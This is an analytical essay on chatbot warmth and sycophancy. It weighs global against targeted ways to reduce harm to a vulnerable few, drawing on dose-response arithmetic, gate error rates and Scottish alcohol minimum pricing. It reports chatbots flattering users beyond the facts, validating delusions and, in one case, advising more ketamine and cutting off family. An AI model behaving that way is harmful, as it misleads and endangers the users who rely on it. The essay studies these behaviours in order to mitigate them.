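# Removing harms to a vulnerable few when they share a cause with what most users value

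## What it means for a harm and a benefit to share a cause

Chatbots, recommender systems and other AI products have traits that most users like but that seriously harm a few. The standard example is a chatbot's friendliness. To prevent the harm, a developer can weaken the trait for everyone, or try to find the people or conversations at risk and change the product only in those cases. How well either approach works depends on how the harm is tied to the benefit, and people can mean different things when they say that a harm and a benefit "share a cause".

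Two cases show how a benefit and a harm may share a cause. *AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines what people write about ChatGPT on Reddit. One parent wrote that they had felt like the most worthless person alive and had at first thought ChatGPT was supportive only because it was agreeable. The parent then mentioned its support to a therapist, who already had a plan for when her client recognised the domestic violence at home. The parent credits ChatGPT with saving the family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The usual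 explanation for such episodes is that chatbots tend to validate whatever users say, but the parent also found validation steadying.

Torres suffered a *tail harm*, meaning serious harm that falls on a small share of users. *Mainstream value* is the benefit or satisfaction that most users get from the same trait, and it is usually much more ordinary than in the parent's story. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 episodes like Torres's. That figure includes only cases that reached the organisation, so it is a minimum and doesn't show how common such episodes are among users.

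Two more terms help explain why one person is harmed and another is not. *Dose* means how strongly a product expresses the trait, and how long and how often a user meets it. *Susceptibility* means how much harm a given dose does to a given person. The two are often hard to separate in real cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found markers of excessive agreement or flattery in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Without logs from unharmed users for comparison, nobody can tell whether these users received an unusually high dose or were unusually susceptible.

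A scoping review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that the outcomes of using a chatbot depend partly on individual vulnerability, but also on whether people use it for practical or emotional purposes. Work by Chandra and colleagues suggests that chance may matter too. The researchers simulated conversations between a validating chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but does not know about the chatbot's bias. Every simulated user began with the same even odds on a question and reasoned in the same way. Some still became nearly certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, because the chatbot kept reinforcing whichever opinion the user happened to voice. If real conversations work at all like this, some users are harmed by bad luck, and screening users in advance would not identify them.

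### Warmth and sycophancy

*Warmth* is language that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, validating or praising a user beyond what the facts support. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats the 5, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls this sycophantic agreement. If the user had written 6 and the model repeated it, that would be genuine agreement. A reply can be sycophantic without being warm, such as a curt "correct" in response to the wrong sum.

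*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for sycophancy in less clear-cut cases. It requires that the user express a belief, preference or view of themselves, that the answer shift towards it, and that the shift make the answer a less reliable guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a bad premise unchallenged. A friendly tone alone meets neither of the last two conditions. The test has so far been piloted on only 48 items, but its criteria are sensible.

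*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) describes a user who insists that the earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them for believing it. A model can soothe the user by agreeing, which is sycophantic. It can lecture about physics and ignore the humiliation, which is cold but not sycophantic. Or it can say plainly that the earth is round and be kind about what happened. Because the third reply is possible, warmth does not logically require sycophancy.

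Researchers disagree about whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models they had trained to sound warmer endorsed more false beliefs, and concluded that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default". They suggest that models learn this pattern from human writing, because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this and blame a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, because retraining on similar conversations with no change of tone did comparable damage.

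Some of the mainstream value may also lie in the agreement itself. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma or isolation sought out and valued ChatGPT's agreeableness, and they argue against removing it for everyone. The support that the parent on Reddit received may not have been sycophantic by Li and colleagues' test, since it seems to have fitted the facts. A chatbot that always sides with its user will be right about a person in a violent home and wrong about Torres, and its tone will be the same in both conversations.

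### How developers change a model

A language model is a large network of numerical weights that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of text. They can then adjust it by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on chosen examples, so that the weights shift and its answers become more like those examples. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's side in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

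In *preference training*, people, or a second model standing in for them, judge which answers are better, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the model learns from a score rather than from examples to imitate, training will strengthen anything that reliably raises the score, whether or not the raters meant to reward it.

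It is also possible to alter a model while it runs and leave its weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the *activations*. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, which researchers usually compute by comparing activations on text with and without the trait. If h stands for the activations at one layer and v for the direction, steering replaces h at every step with

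h' = h + a·v

Here v is the *steering vector* and a is the *steering strength*. A positive a strengthens the trait, and a negative a suppresses it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using a negative a to remedy unwanted habits left by fine-tuning. Because a can take any value, it can also serve as a dose. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots with five different values of a, from −1 to +1. The chatbots ranged from cold and formal at −1 to openly seeking a relationship with the user at +1.

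### Three meanings of "shared cause"

The loosest link between a harm and a benefit is a *shared training signal*, where a single rating rewards both the valued behaviour and the harmful one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,604 participants read or took part in exchanges with an AI about personal conflicts. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again. A developer who trains on ratings like these will unintentionally reward flattery along with comfort.

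Such a signal doesn't necessarily link the two behaviours inside the model, so the remedy is to reward something else. The timing of the ratings may matter a good deal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Developers mostly collect ratings after single interactions, when the appeal is strongest.

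A *shared representation* is a tighter link, in which the same internal activity drives both behaviours. Steering makes the idea fairly exact. Let u be a direction of length one along which the model's activations govern sycophancy. After steering along a warmth vector v, the component of the activations along u is

h'·u = h·u + a(v·u)

If v and u are at right angles, v·u is zero and turning warmth down doesn't change this component. If they point the same way, warmth and this component can only change together.

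This is somewhat too simple, because later layers can recombine what one layer keeps separate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering vectors for general critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68% and 98% of the sycophancy reduction of a purpose-built vector in two models, despite having little geometric similarity to it. Directions that look unrelated can evidently produce similar behaviour, so a right angle between warmth and sycophancy would be encouraging but would not show that the two can be separated.

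Some evidence suggests that sycophancy and warmth share a cause in language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong essay that summarises their work, the "loving", "happy" and "calm" directions were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but also harsher. If this pattern is general, a developer has to either find another direction that affects only sycophancy or accept the harshness and limit it to conversations where the risk justifies it.

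The third possibility is a *shared reaction*, which occurs in the user, outside the model. One response, most plausibly the feeling of being understood, produces both comfort and dependence. Experiments provide decent support for the comfort side. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), accepts the finding but describes the relief as temporary.

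The evidence on dependence is weaker. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China who used companion chatbots. The more fully the chatbot met their psychological needs, including the need for connection, the more problematic dependence they reported (standardised coefficient 0.317). A one-off survey cannot show which came first. The dependence scale also includes a question about feeling understood, so some of the correlation may come from overlap between the two measures.

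In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots raised both the feeling of being understood, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and sadness at parting from the chatbot, by about 6. Over four weeks, however, feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all the chatbots, while sadness at parting rose by 1.9. If the feeling simply produced the attachment, we would expect the two to rise and fall together. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end. Still, the result suggests that comfort and dependence can change separately, at least after the first few conversations.

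If the same reaction in users causes both the harm and the benefit, changing the model's internals will not help much, because any answer that makes a user feel understood will have both effects. Developers can still change how often people get such answers, who gets them, or what else the product offers alongside them, such as encouragement to call a friend.

All three links can hold in one product because they lie along a single causal chain. Training shapes the model's internals, the internals produce the answers, and the answers cause reactions in users. A developer can remove the harm and keep the value only by intervening after the point where the two diverge, so the later they diverge, the fewer places there are to intervene. If the comforting answer itself causes the dependence, for example, separate representations inside the model don't help the developer.

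### Global and targeted mitigation

A *global mitigation* lowers or alters the trait for every user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in ten-turn conversations with simulated users who kept pressing for agreement. By default, the models tended to give way. An instruction to put accuracy first, applied in every conversation, made them firmer but also cold and dismissive. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was also global, since it changed the product for people who had enjoyed the flattery without being harmed. Developers can make a global change without knowing who is at risk, but if the harm and the value share a representation or a reaction, every user loses some of the value.

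A *targeted mitigation* acts only on selected users, conversations or items. A detector, called a *gate*, determines when it acts. Moore and colleagues cite an example that OpenAI described in August 2025, in which a conversation goes to a human reviewer when the user indicates a risk of physical harm. The chatbot doesn't change for anyone else. This can work even where harm and value have the same cause inside the model, provided that the dangerous cases look different from the outside. A conversation like Torres's, about a false universe, could go on for a long time before it triggered a gate for physical danger.

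Some measures fall in between. Shi and colleagues instructed the model GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. The instruction is present in every conversation but changes the tone only in some, and the model itself selects which, so the measure is best counted as targeted. On a test of general knowledge, an instruction to be warm everywhere cut accuracy from 73% to 62%, while the selective instruction scored highest of all the prompts they tried. None of the prompts reduced sycophancy much, and it stayed at 89% even under the best of them.

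### Which evidence bears on which link

The natural way to test for a shared training signal is to train models on user feedback, change what the ratings reward, and check whether sycophancy falls while what users value remains. For a shared representation, the equivalent test is to steer a model along one direction and measure both behaviours. Fine-tuning a model for warmth is harder to interpret. If its errors rise, the cause may be a representation that warmth and sycophancy share, warm examples that happened to contain more agreement, or the retraining itself. Only comparison models trained on the same conversations in a different tone can begin to separate these causes.

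Identifying a shared reaction requires trials with people, not just experiments on a model. The trials must measure comfort and dependence in the same participants, over weeks rather than minutes. Even then, experimenters control which chatbot participants use but do not directly control how it makes them feel, so the claim that feeling understood causes both comfort and dependence always rests on a further inference. Dose-response reasoning cannot identify any of the three links, but it can predict how much harm and value a weaker dose would remove if they share a cause.

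Observational studies of deployed chatbots, recommender systems and content moderation cover enough users to include rare cases that a trial of a few thousand people would probably miss. They can show whether harm and value moved together when a company changed its product. But companies usually change several things at once and seldom keep an unchanged group for comparison, so even a clear change in both doesn't establish which link produced it.

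## What dose-response reasoning predicts

A *dose-response curve* shows how an outcome changes as the dose rises. If developers had one curve for the benefit of a trait like warmth and another for its harm, they could calculate how far to turn the trait down. They rarely have either curve, but they can still infer quite a lot from the curves' general shape and work through the arithmetic to see which facts matter most.

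Let d be the dose of the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be a user's susceptibility. Each user gets a benefit b(d) and suffers a harm h(d, s). Welfare per user at dose d is then

W(d) = average over users of [b(d) − h(d, s)] = b(d) − H(d)

where H(d) is the harm averaged over all users, including the large majority who suffer none. The model puts benefit and harm on one scale, so somebody has to judge how many pleasant conversations weigh as much as one psychotic episode. It also assumes that the two share a cause, so that a single dial moves both.

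### When a small cut costs little

If the developer has set the dose where the benefit is highest, and the benefit curve is smooth, the curve's slope is zero there. A small cut of size δ therefore loses only about ½|b″|δ² of benefit, where b″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The cut removes about H′δ of harm, where H′ is the slope of the average harm curve. Halving the cut halves the harm removed but quarters the benefit lost, so a small enough cut raises welfare as long as average harm is rising with the dose at that point.

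Take b(d) = 1 − (d − 0.5)² and let harm be proportional to the dose, H(d) = kd. The benefit peaks at 1 when d is 0.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 costs 0.2² = 0.04 of benefit and removes 40% of the harm. Deeper cuts become steadily more expensive:

| New dose | Benefit lost | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

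The first fifth of the harm costs 0.01 to remove and the last fifth costs 0.09.

The cut to 0.3 is worth making if 0.2k is more than 0.04, which means that average harm at the starting dose must be above 0.1. If one user in 1,000 is susceptible and nobody else is harmed, each susceptible user must lose more than 100 times what an ordinary user gains. A suicide or a psychotic episode could easily meet that condition, but a week of leaning too much on a chatbot would not. The best dose in this example is 0.5 − k/2, so some cut always helps, but when the harm is mild or very rare the best cut may be too small for anyone to notice.

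The argument fails if the product isn't at the peak of the benefit curve. On the same curve, cutting the trait by another 0.2 from 0.3 lowers the benefit by 0.12, three times as much as the first cut. If benefit rises in a straight line from zero, 40% less of the trait means 40% less benefit. A developer who tunes a product for engagement may also overshoot the dose that is best for users, and Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate flattering answers more highly suggests how this could happen. Reducing the trait from 0.7 to 0.5 would then raise the benefit by 0.04 and remove 29% of the harm. Only measured curves, such as those from Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, can show which case applies.

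A small average loss can also hide large losses for some users. Suppose half the users prefer a dose of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, with benefit following the same curve around each preference. Average benefit still peaks at 0.5, and a cut to 0.3 still lowers it by 0.04, but the first group gains 0.12 and the second loses 0.20. If the people who want the most warmth are isolated or traumatised, like some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied, the loss falls on those with the fewest alternatives.

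The shape of the harm curve matters just as much. If harm grows with the square of the dose, going from 0.5 to 0.3 removes 64% of it. If harm grows with the square root, the same cut removes only 23%. And if harm sets in at a dose of 0.2 and gets no worse at higher doses, the cut removes none of it, but everyone still loses some benefit.

Users may also change their behavior in response. The developer directly controls only the strength of the trait, and users decide how long they spend with it. If the dose is strength multiplied by hours, a user who meets 20% less warmth but talks for 25% longer receives the same dose as before. Others may switch to a warmer product.

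### How the tail is shaped

So far we have assumed that every user receives the same dose. In practice doses vary widely, and serious harm may begin only above some threshold. If so, the effect of cutting everyone's dose depends on how many people are just above the threshold and how many are far above it.

Suppose doses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean. About 0.135% of users are above it. If the developer lowers everyone's dose by 0.25 standard deviations, that share falls by 57%, to 0.058%. With the threshold at 1 standard deviation, the same shift would reduce the share above it by only a third. The tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that most people above a high threshold are only just above it, and a small reduction in dose brings them below it.

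Heavy-tailed distributions behave differently. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the share of users above a dose t is (m/t)², where m is the lowest dose anyone receives. If every dose falls by 10%, the share above a fixed threshold falls by 19%, to 0.9² = 0.81 of what it was, however high the threshold is. The average dose among users still above the threshold remains twice the threshold.

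These two calculations aren't directly comparable, because one subtracts a fixed amount from each dose and the other a percentage. But the contrast remains when both distributions get the same 10% cut. For a normal distribution whose mean is 4 standard deviations above zero, the cut reduces the share of doses more than 3 standard deviations above the original mean by about 94%. For the Pareto tail, it reduces the share above the threshold by 19%. Subtracting a fixed amount from a Pareto tail has even less effect. If the threshold is ten times the minimum dose and every dose falls by a tenth of that minimum, the share above the threshold falls by about 2%.

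A developer therefore needs to know the shape of the tail before predicting what a global cut will do, and small studies reveal little about it. Under a normal distribution, a trial with 2,000 participants would include about three people more than 3 standard deviations from the mean in that tail, which is too few to show whether it is thin or heavy.

### What a gate costs

A targeted mitigation lets most users keep what they value, but its gate misclassifies some users. *Sensitivity* is the share of at-risk users whom the gate flags, and *specificity* is the share of other users whom it does not flag. The *base rate* is the share of all users who are at risk.

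Suppose a product has a million users, 1,000 of whom are at risk, and a gate with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The gate flags 900 of the people at risk and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, or 9,990 people. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct.

The low figure results mostly from the base rate. If 1 user in 100 were at risk, 48% of the same gate's flags would be correct, and if 1 in 10,000 were, less than 1% would be. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% in the original example would also increase the share of correct flags, to 47%. Some chatbot companies have measured how often crisis conversations occur, and anyone assessing a real gate should use those rates in the calculation.

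Even if 92% of the users a gate flags are flagged by mistake, the gate can be useful, depending on what happens to flagged users. In the welfare model, if the developer cuts the trait from 0.5 to 0.3 for all one million users, each loses 0.04 units of welfare, or 40,000 in total, and 40% of the harm is removed. Making the same cut only for flagged users removes 36% of the harm, and the wrongly flagged lose about 400 units in total, a hundredth as much. Switching the trait off completely for flagged users removes 90% of the harm, and the wrongly flagged lose about 2,500 units.

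For the false flags to cause as large a total loss as the global cut, each wrongly flagged person would have to lose about 4 units, four times the most the product can give them. A slightly cooler conversation would cause a far smaller loss. A locked account might cause one that large for someone who relies on the product, and a visit from the police certainly could. A developer can therefore tolerate more errors when the response to a flag is milder.

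The comparison could still be wrong in several ways. The 90% sensitivity assumes that at-risk users can be identified before they are harmed, which fails if harm is partly due to chance, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Specificity also has to be measured per user. If a gate judges each conversation separately, with a 1% error rate and independent errors, a harmless user who has 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The calculation also leaves out the burden on all million users of having their conversations scanned.

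### Rose's two strategies

The choice between targeted and global mitigation has a precedent in public health. In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated two questions that his colleagues tended to treat as one: why one person falls ill and another doesn't, and why one population has more illness than another. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* recounts how he drew two approaches to prevention from this distinction. A *high-risk strategy* finds susceptible individuals and protects them, as targeted mitigation does, while a *population strategy* shifts the distribution of risk for everyone, as global mitigation does.

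Rose generally prioritised the population strategy, because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but only 13% of the cases. A programme confined to these older mothers would have missed most cases, even with perfect tests.

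He also saw why it is hard to persuade people to accept population strategies. The *prevention paradox* is that a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. In the worked example, a million users each give up 0.04 of benefit, and the 999,000 who get nothing back could reasonably complain.

Rose also pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility. Similarly, most users of the same chatbot encounter similar levels of warmth and sycophancy, so comparing harmed and unharmed users may reveal loneliness or a history of psychosis but miss the contribution of warmth or sycophancy. To find that contribution, researchers need to compare chatbots that differ in these traits, or the same chatbot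 before and after the traits change.

Rose was cautious about some measures applied to everyone. In a World Health Organization trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about 1 person in 1,000 each year. When most people stand to gain very little, even a tiny risk can outweigh the benefit. Rose was willing to presume that removing a recent, abnormal exposure was safe, but he wanted proper evidence before anyone added a new protection for everybody. By that standard, withdrawing an update that had made a chatbot more flattering needs less evidence than instructing the chatbot to challenge every user.

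Better prediction weakens the case for the population strategy. In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) note that Rose compared this strategy with treating people who had one raised risk factor, such as cholesterol. Doctors have since learned to combine age, blood pressure, smoking and other factors into an overall risk, and Manuel and colleagues argue that Rose's preference for the population strategy needs re-evaluating for heart disease. Similarly, the performance of a gate that reacts to single words is a poor guide to what targeted mitigation could achieve with a model that reads the whole conversation.

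### A test from alcohol policy

Alcohol is a useful comparison because most drinkers enjoy it, a minority suffer badly, and researchers can measure the dose. Since 1 May 2018, Scotland has banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50 pence a unit (8 grams of pure alcohol). The price floor applies to everyone. England did not introduce one, so researchers could use it as a natural control group.

*Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared monthly rates in the two countries from 2012 to the end of 2020. Scottish alcohol sales had fallen by 3%, according to an earlier estimate. Deaths from conditions caused wholly by alcohol were 13.4% lower than expected without the policy (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%), or about 156 fewer deaths a year. Hospital admissions were an estimated 4.1% lower, though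 the data are also compatible with no change.

The fall in deaths looks fairly reliable. It barely changed when the researchers left out the pandemic or used different control groups, and it mostly disappeared when they pretended that the policy had begun six months earlier. However, admissions for acute problems such as intoxication may have risen (by 9.9%, with an interval from −1.1% to 22.0%). Wyper and colleagues suggest that the policy led some drinkers to switch from cider to spirits or spend less on food, and so get drunk faster.

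Deaths fell by more than four times as much as sales, in percentage terms. One explanation is a steep harm curve, and Wyper and colleagues note that most of the curves linking alcohol to ill health are exponential. The other is that the heaviest drinkers cut down more than everyone else. The price floor affected only cheap alcohol, which makes up more of what heavy drinkers buy. In *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) report that harmful drinkers (women who drink more than 35 units a week and men who drink more than 50) bought 58% of their units for less than 60 pence, compared with 28% for moderate drinkers. In *Price floors and externality correction*, Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2022) found that the heaviest drinkers reduced their purchases most. They calculate that a price floor works better than a uniform tax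 on alcohol if an extra drink does at least moderately more damage to other people when the drinker is a heavy drinker rather than a lighter one.

Scotland therefore tested a rule that applied to everyone but affected some people more than others, rather than an equal cut for all. The closest equivalent for a chatbot might be a limit that applies to all users but that most never reach, such as switching to a plainer tone after three hours of conversation. Such a rule would not require anyone to judge who is vulnerable, but it would not help someone harmed by a short conversation.

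The Scottish studies provide much less evidence about lost benefits, because they counted deaths, hospital admissions and purchases and did not measure how much pleasure moderate drinkers lost. Wyper and colleagues cite evidence that households which bought little alcohol barely changed what they bought, which suggests that the loss was small. This inference relies on purchasing behaviour, though, and a chatbot's users might keep using it just as much while liking it less.

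Scotland raised its minimum price for a unit of alcohol from 50 to 65 pence in September 2024. Holmes and colleagues' simulation predicts that this cuts consumption by 12.0% and the number of harmful drinkers by 29.4%, compared with keeping the price at 50 pence. The prediction depends heavily on how drinkers are assumed to respond to prices. When the researchers used older estimates of that response, the fall in consumption shrank by more than two-thirds. Alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland fell 3% to 1,152 in 2025, the first full calendar year at the new price, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%* (2026). In England they rose, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). The difference is in the direction the simulation predicts, but Scotland had only 33 fewer deaths in a single year, too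 few to tell a policy effect from ordinary variation.

### When heavy users suffer most of the harm

Critics of population strategies object that many harms are concentrated in heavy users, so a measure aimed at everyone mostly bothers people who were never in danger. Alcohol researchers often use "prevention paradox" more narrowly than Rose did, to mean that most alcohol-related harm occurs among lower-risk drinkers because there are so many of them. *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries* points out that whether this is true depends on how risk rises with drinking. For the heaviest-drinking 10% to account for half the harm, their individual risk must be nine times that of everyone else.

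*Alcohol and the preventive paradox* (Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä, 2007) linked Finnish national drinking surveys to hospital and death records. The 90% of men who drank least accounted for 70% of alcohol-related admissions and 64% of alcohol-related deaths, which implies that the heaviest-drinking tenth had roughly five times the others' risk of an alcohol-related death. Among women, the lighter-drinking 90% accounted for 93% of the deaths. That would imply that the heaviest drinkers had a lower risk than the rest, so it probably reflects a small number of deaths or a poor measure of drinking.

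*Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 4,338 drinkers about harms such as debt, fights and accidents. People dependent on alcohol made up 6.9% of drinkers and reported 27.4% of the harms. Those who never drank heavily made up 31% and reported 13.9%. Harm was concentrated among dependent drinkers, but preventing all of theirs would still have left almost three-quarters of the total.

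These figures may not apply to chatbots. In both countries the heavy group's risk was around five times everyone else's, a ratio low enough to favour global measures. If a chatbot induces delusions only in the 1 user in 1,000 who is susceptible, those users suffer all of the harm, so the large number of other users is no reason for a global cut. A global cut could still be the right choice, but only if nobody can identify the susceptible users or if it would take little away from everyone else.

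A more serious version of the objection is that the heaviest users may not respond to a global measure at all. *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy* (Buykx, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 706 people in treatment for alcohol problems in Scotland and northern England. In Scotland, the share who paid less than 50 pence a unit on average fell from 61% before the price floor to 6% a few months after it. Average consumption fell from 188 units a week to 168 but was back at 192 by the final round of interviews, and the trend did not differ significantly from England's. *Evaluating the effects of minimum unit pricing in Scotland* (Stevely, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that the share of people drinking at hazardous levels, the band below harmful, fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the share drinking at harmful levels did not change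 significantly.

Neither result shows that the heaviest drinkers kept drinking as much as before. Buykx and colleagues designed their study to detect a fall of about 20%, so it could easily have missed one of 5% or 10%. They also interviewed different people in each round, all of them in treatment, so they would have missed anyone who had cut down enough to stay out of treatment. Stevely and colleagues counted people drinking above a threshold, so someone who went from 90 units a week to 70 would not have changed the count. Wyper and colleagues found a 23% fall in deaths from alcohol dependence syndrome, and Holmes and colleagues argue that deaths could fall that quickly only if people who were already ill drank less. That seems the most plausible explanation, though the price may still have hardly affected a group of the very heaviest drinkers.

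Who counts as a heavy user also depends on how researchers measure the dose. *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems* reanalyses earlier data together with an Australian survey, and finds that the paradox disappears when dose means the amount a person drank on a particular day. Many of the "moderate" drinkers who came to harm had drunk heavily that day. The chatbot counterpart would be someone who uses the product lightly in most weeks but talks to it all through one bad night. A gate based on average use would miss this person, but one that responds to the current conversation might catch them.

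## Randomised trials with people

Dose-response curves are hypothetical until someone gives different doses to different people and measures what happens. A randomised trial assigns people to different versions of a chatbot at random. Each group then has similar proportions of lonely people, heavy users and sceptics, so a later difference between the groups comes from the version or from luck.

### Five strengths of one trait

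Kirk and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to measuring a dose-response curve for a chatbot's personality. They trained a steering vector on pairs of answers, one seeking a bond with the user and the other avoiding it, and added it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The trait they varied, which they call relationship-seeking, is broader than warmth and includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user.

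The researchers steered the models rather than writing the personality into their instructions, because users can override instructions by asking a chatbot to behave differently. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. The scores of strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points whatever the user asked for.

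The main trial had a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered the closing questions a month later. It was also random whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference.

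Over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, on 100-point scales, but not more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3). Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at +0.5 and then fell, so the chatbot seems to have put some people off at +1.

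Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where real products fall on these curves. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39), which is on the rising part of the curves, so turning the trait down from there lowers both appeal and attachment. In the welfare model, a small cut loses almost no benefit only at the top of the benefit curve. If appeal is the benefit, even a small cut from 0.28 therefore loses more than a negligible amount. However, the trial tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

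How much a chatbot appeals to people may be a poor measure of how much it benefits them. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing (−0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.10 to 0.06). It also had no detectable effect on social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection (0.05, interval −0.04 to 0.13). People felt slightly better straight after talking to these versions, by about 3 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. If health is the benefit that matters, the trial provides no evidence that making chatbots less relationship-seeking for everyone would reduce it.

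These intervals rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, but we can learn almost nothing from them about severe harm to a few users. If the trait lowered the emotional health of one user in 1,000 by three standard deviations, which would be catastrophic for that person, the average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the personality. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. However, they did no worse than the single-session participants, and the policy group did better than those participants. Kirk and colleagues therefore interpret the difference more as a missed benefit than as harm. The comparison with the single-session participants is weaker than the others because the researchers did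 not randomise people between the two trials.

### How the effects changed over a month

The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their early advantage in engagement by the twentieth session. About half of the loss came from people tiring of them (−0.17 points per session) and the rest from people warming to the relationship-avoiding versions (+0.19). A company that made its chatbot less relationship-seeking would probably see its worst ratings in the first week.

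Participants' sadness at parting grew over time with every version, and it grew 0.6 points a week faster for each unit of steering strength. Going from +0.5 to −0.5 would slow the growth by only about a quarter, and a developer can't remove the rest by adjusting the personality. The trait affected the overall level of sadness more clearly than its growth.

Participants' stated interest in AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher after four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot than after four weeks with a relationship-avoiding one. There was no such difference after a single session, so a short trial would have missed the effect.

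All of these are self-reports. Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose at the end between leaving at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session trial. But participants were not significantly more likely on average to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version, possibly out of curiosity. The behavioural evidence that the trait causes attachment is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

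### The "dependency" profile

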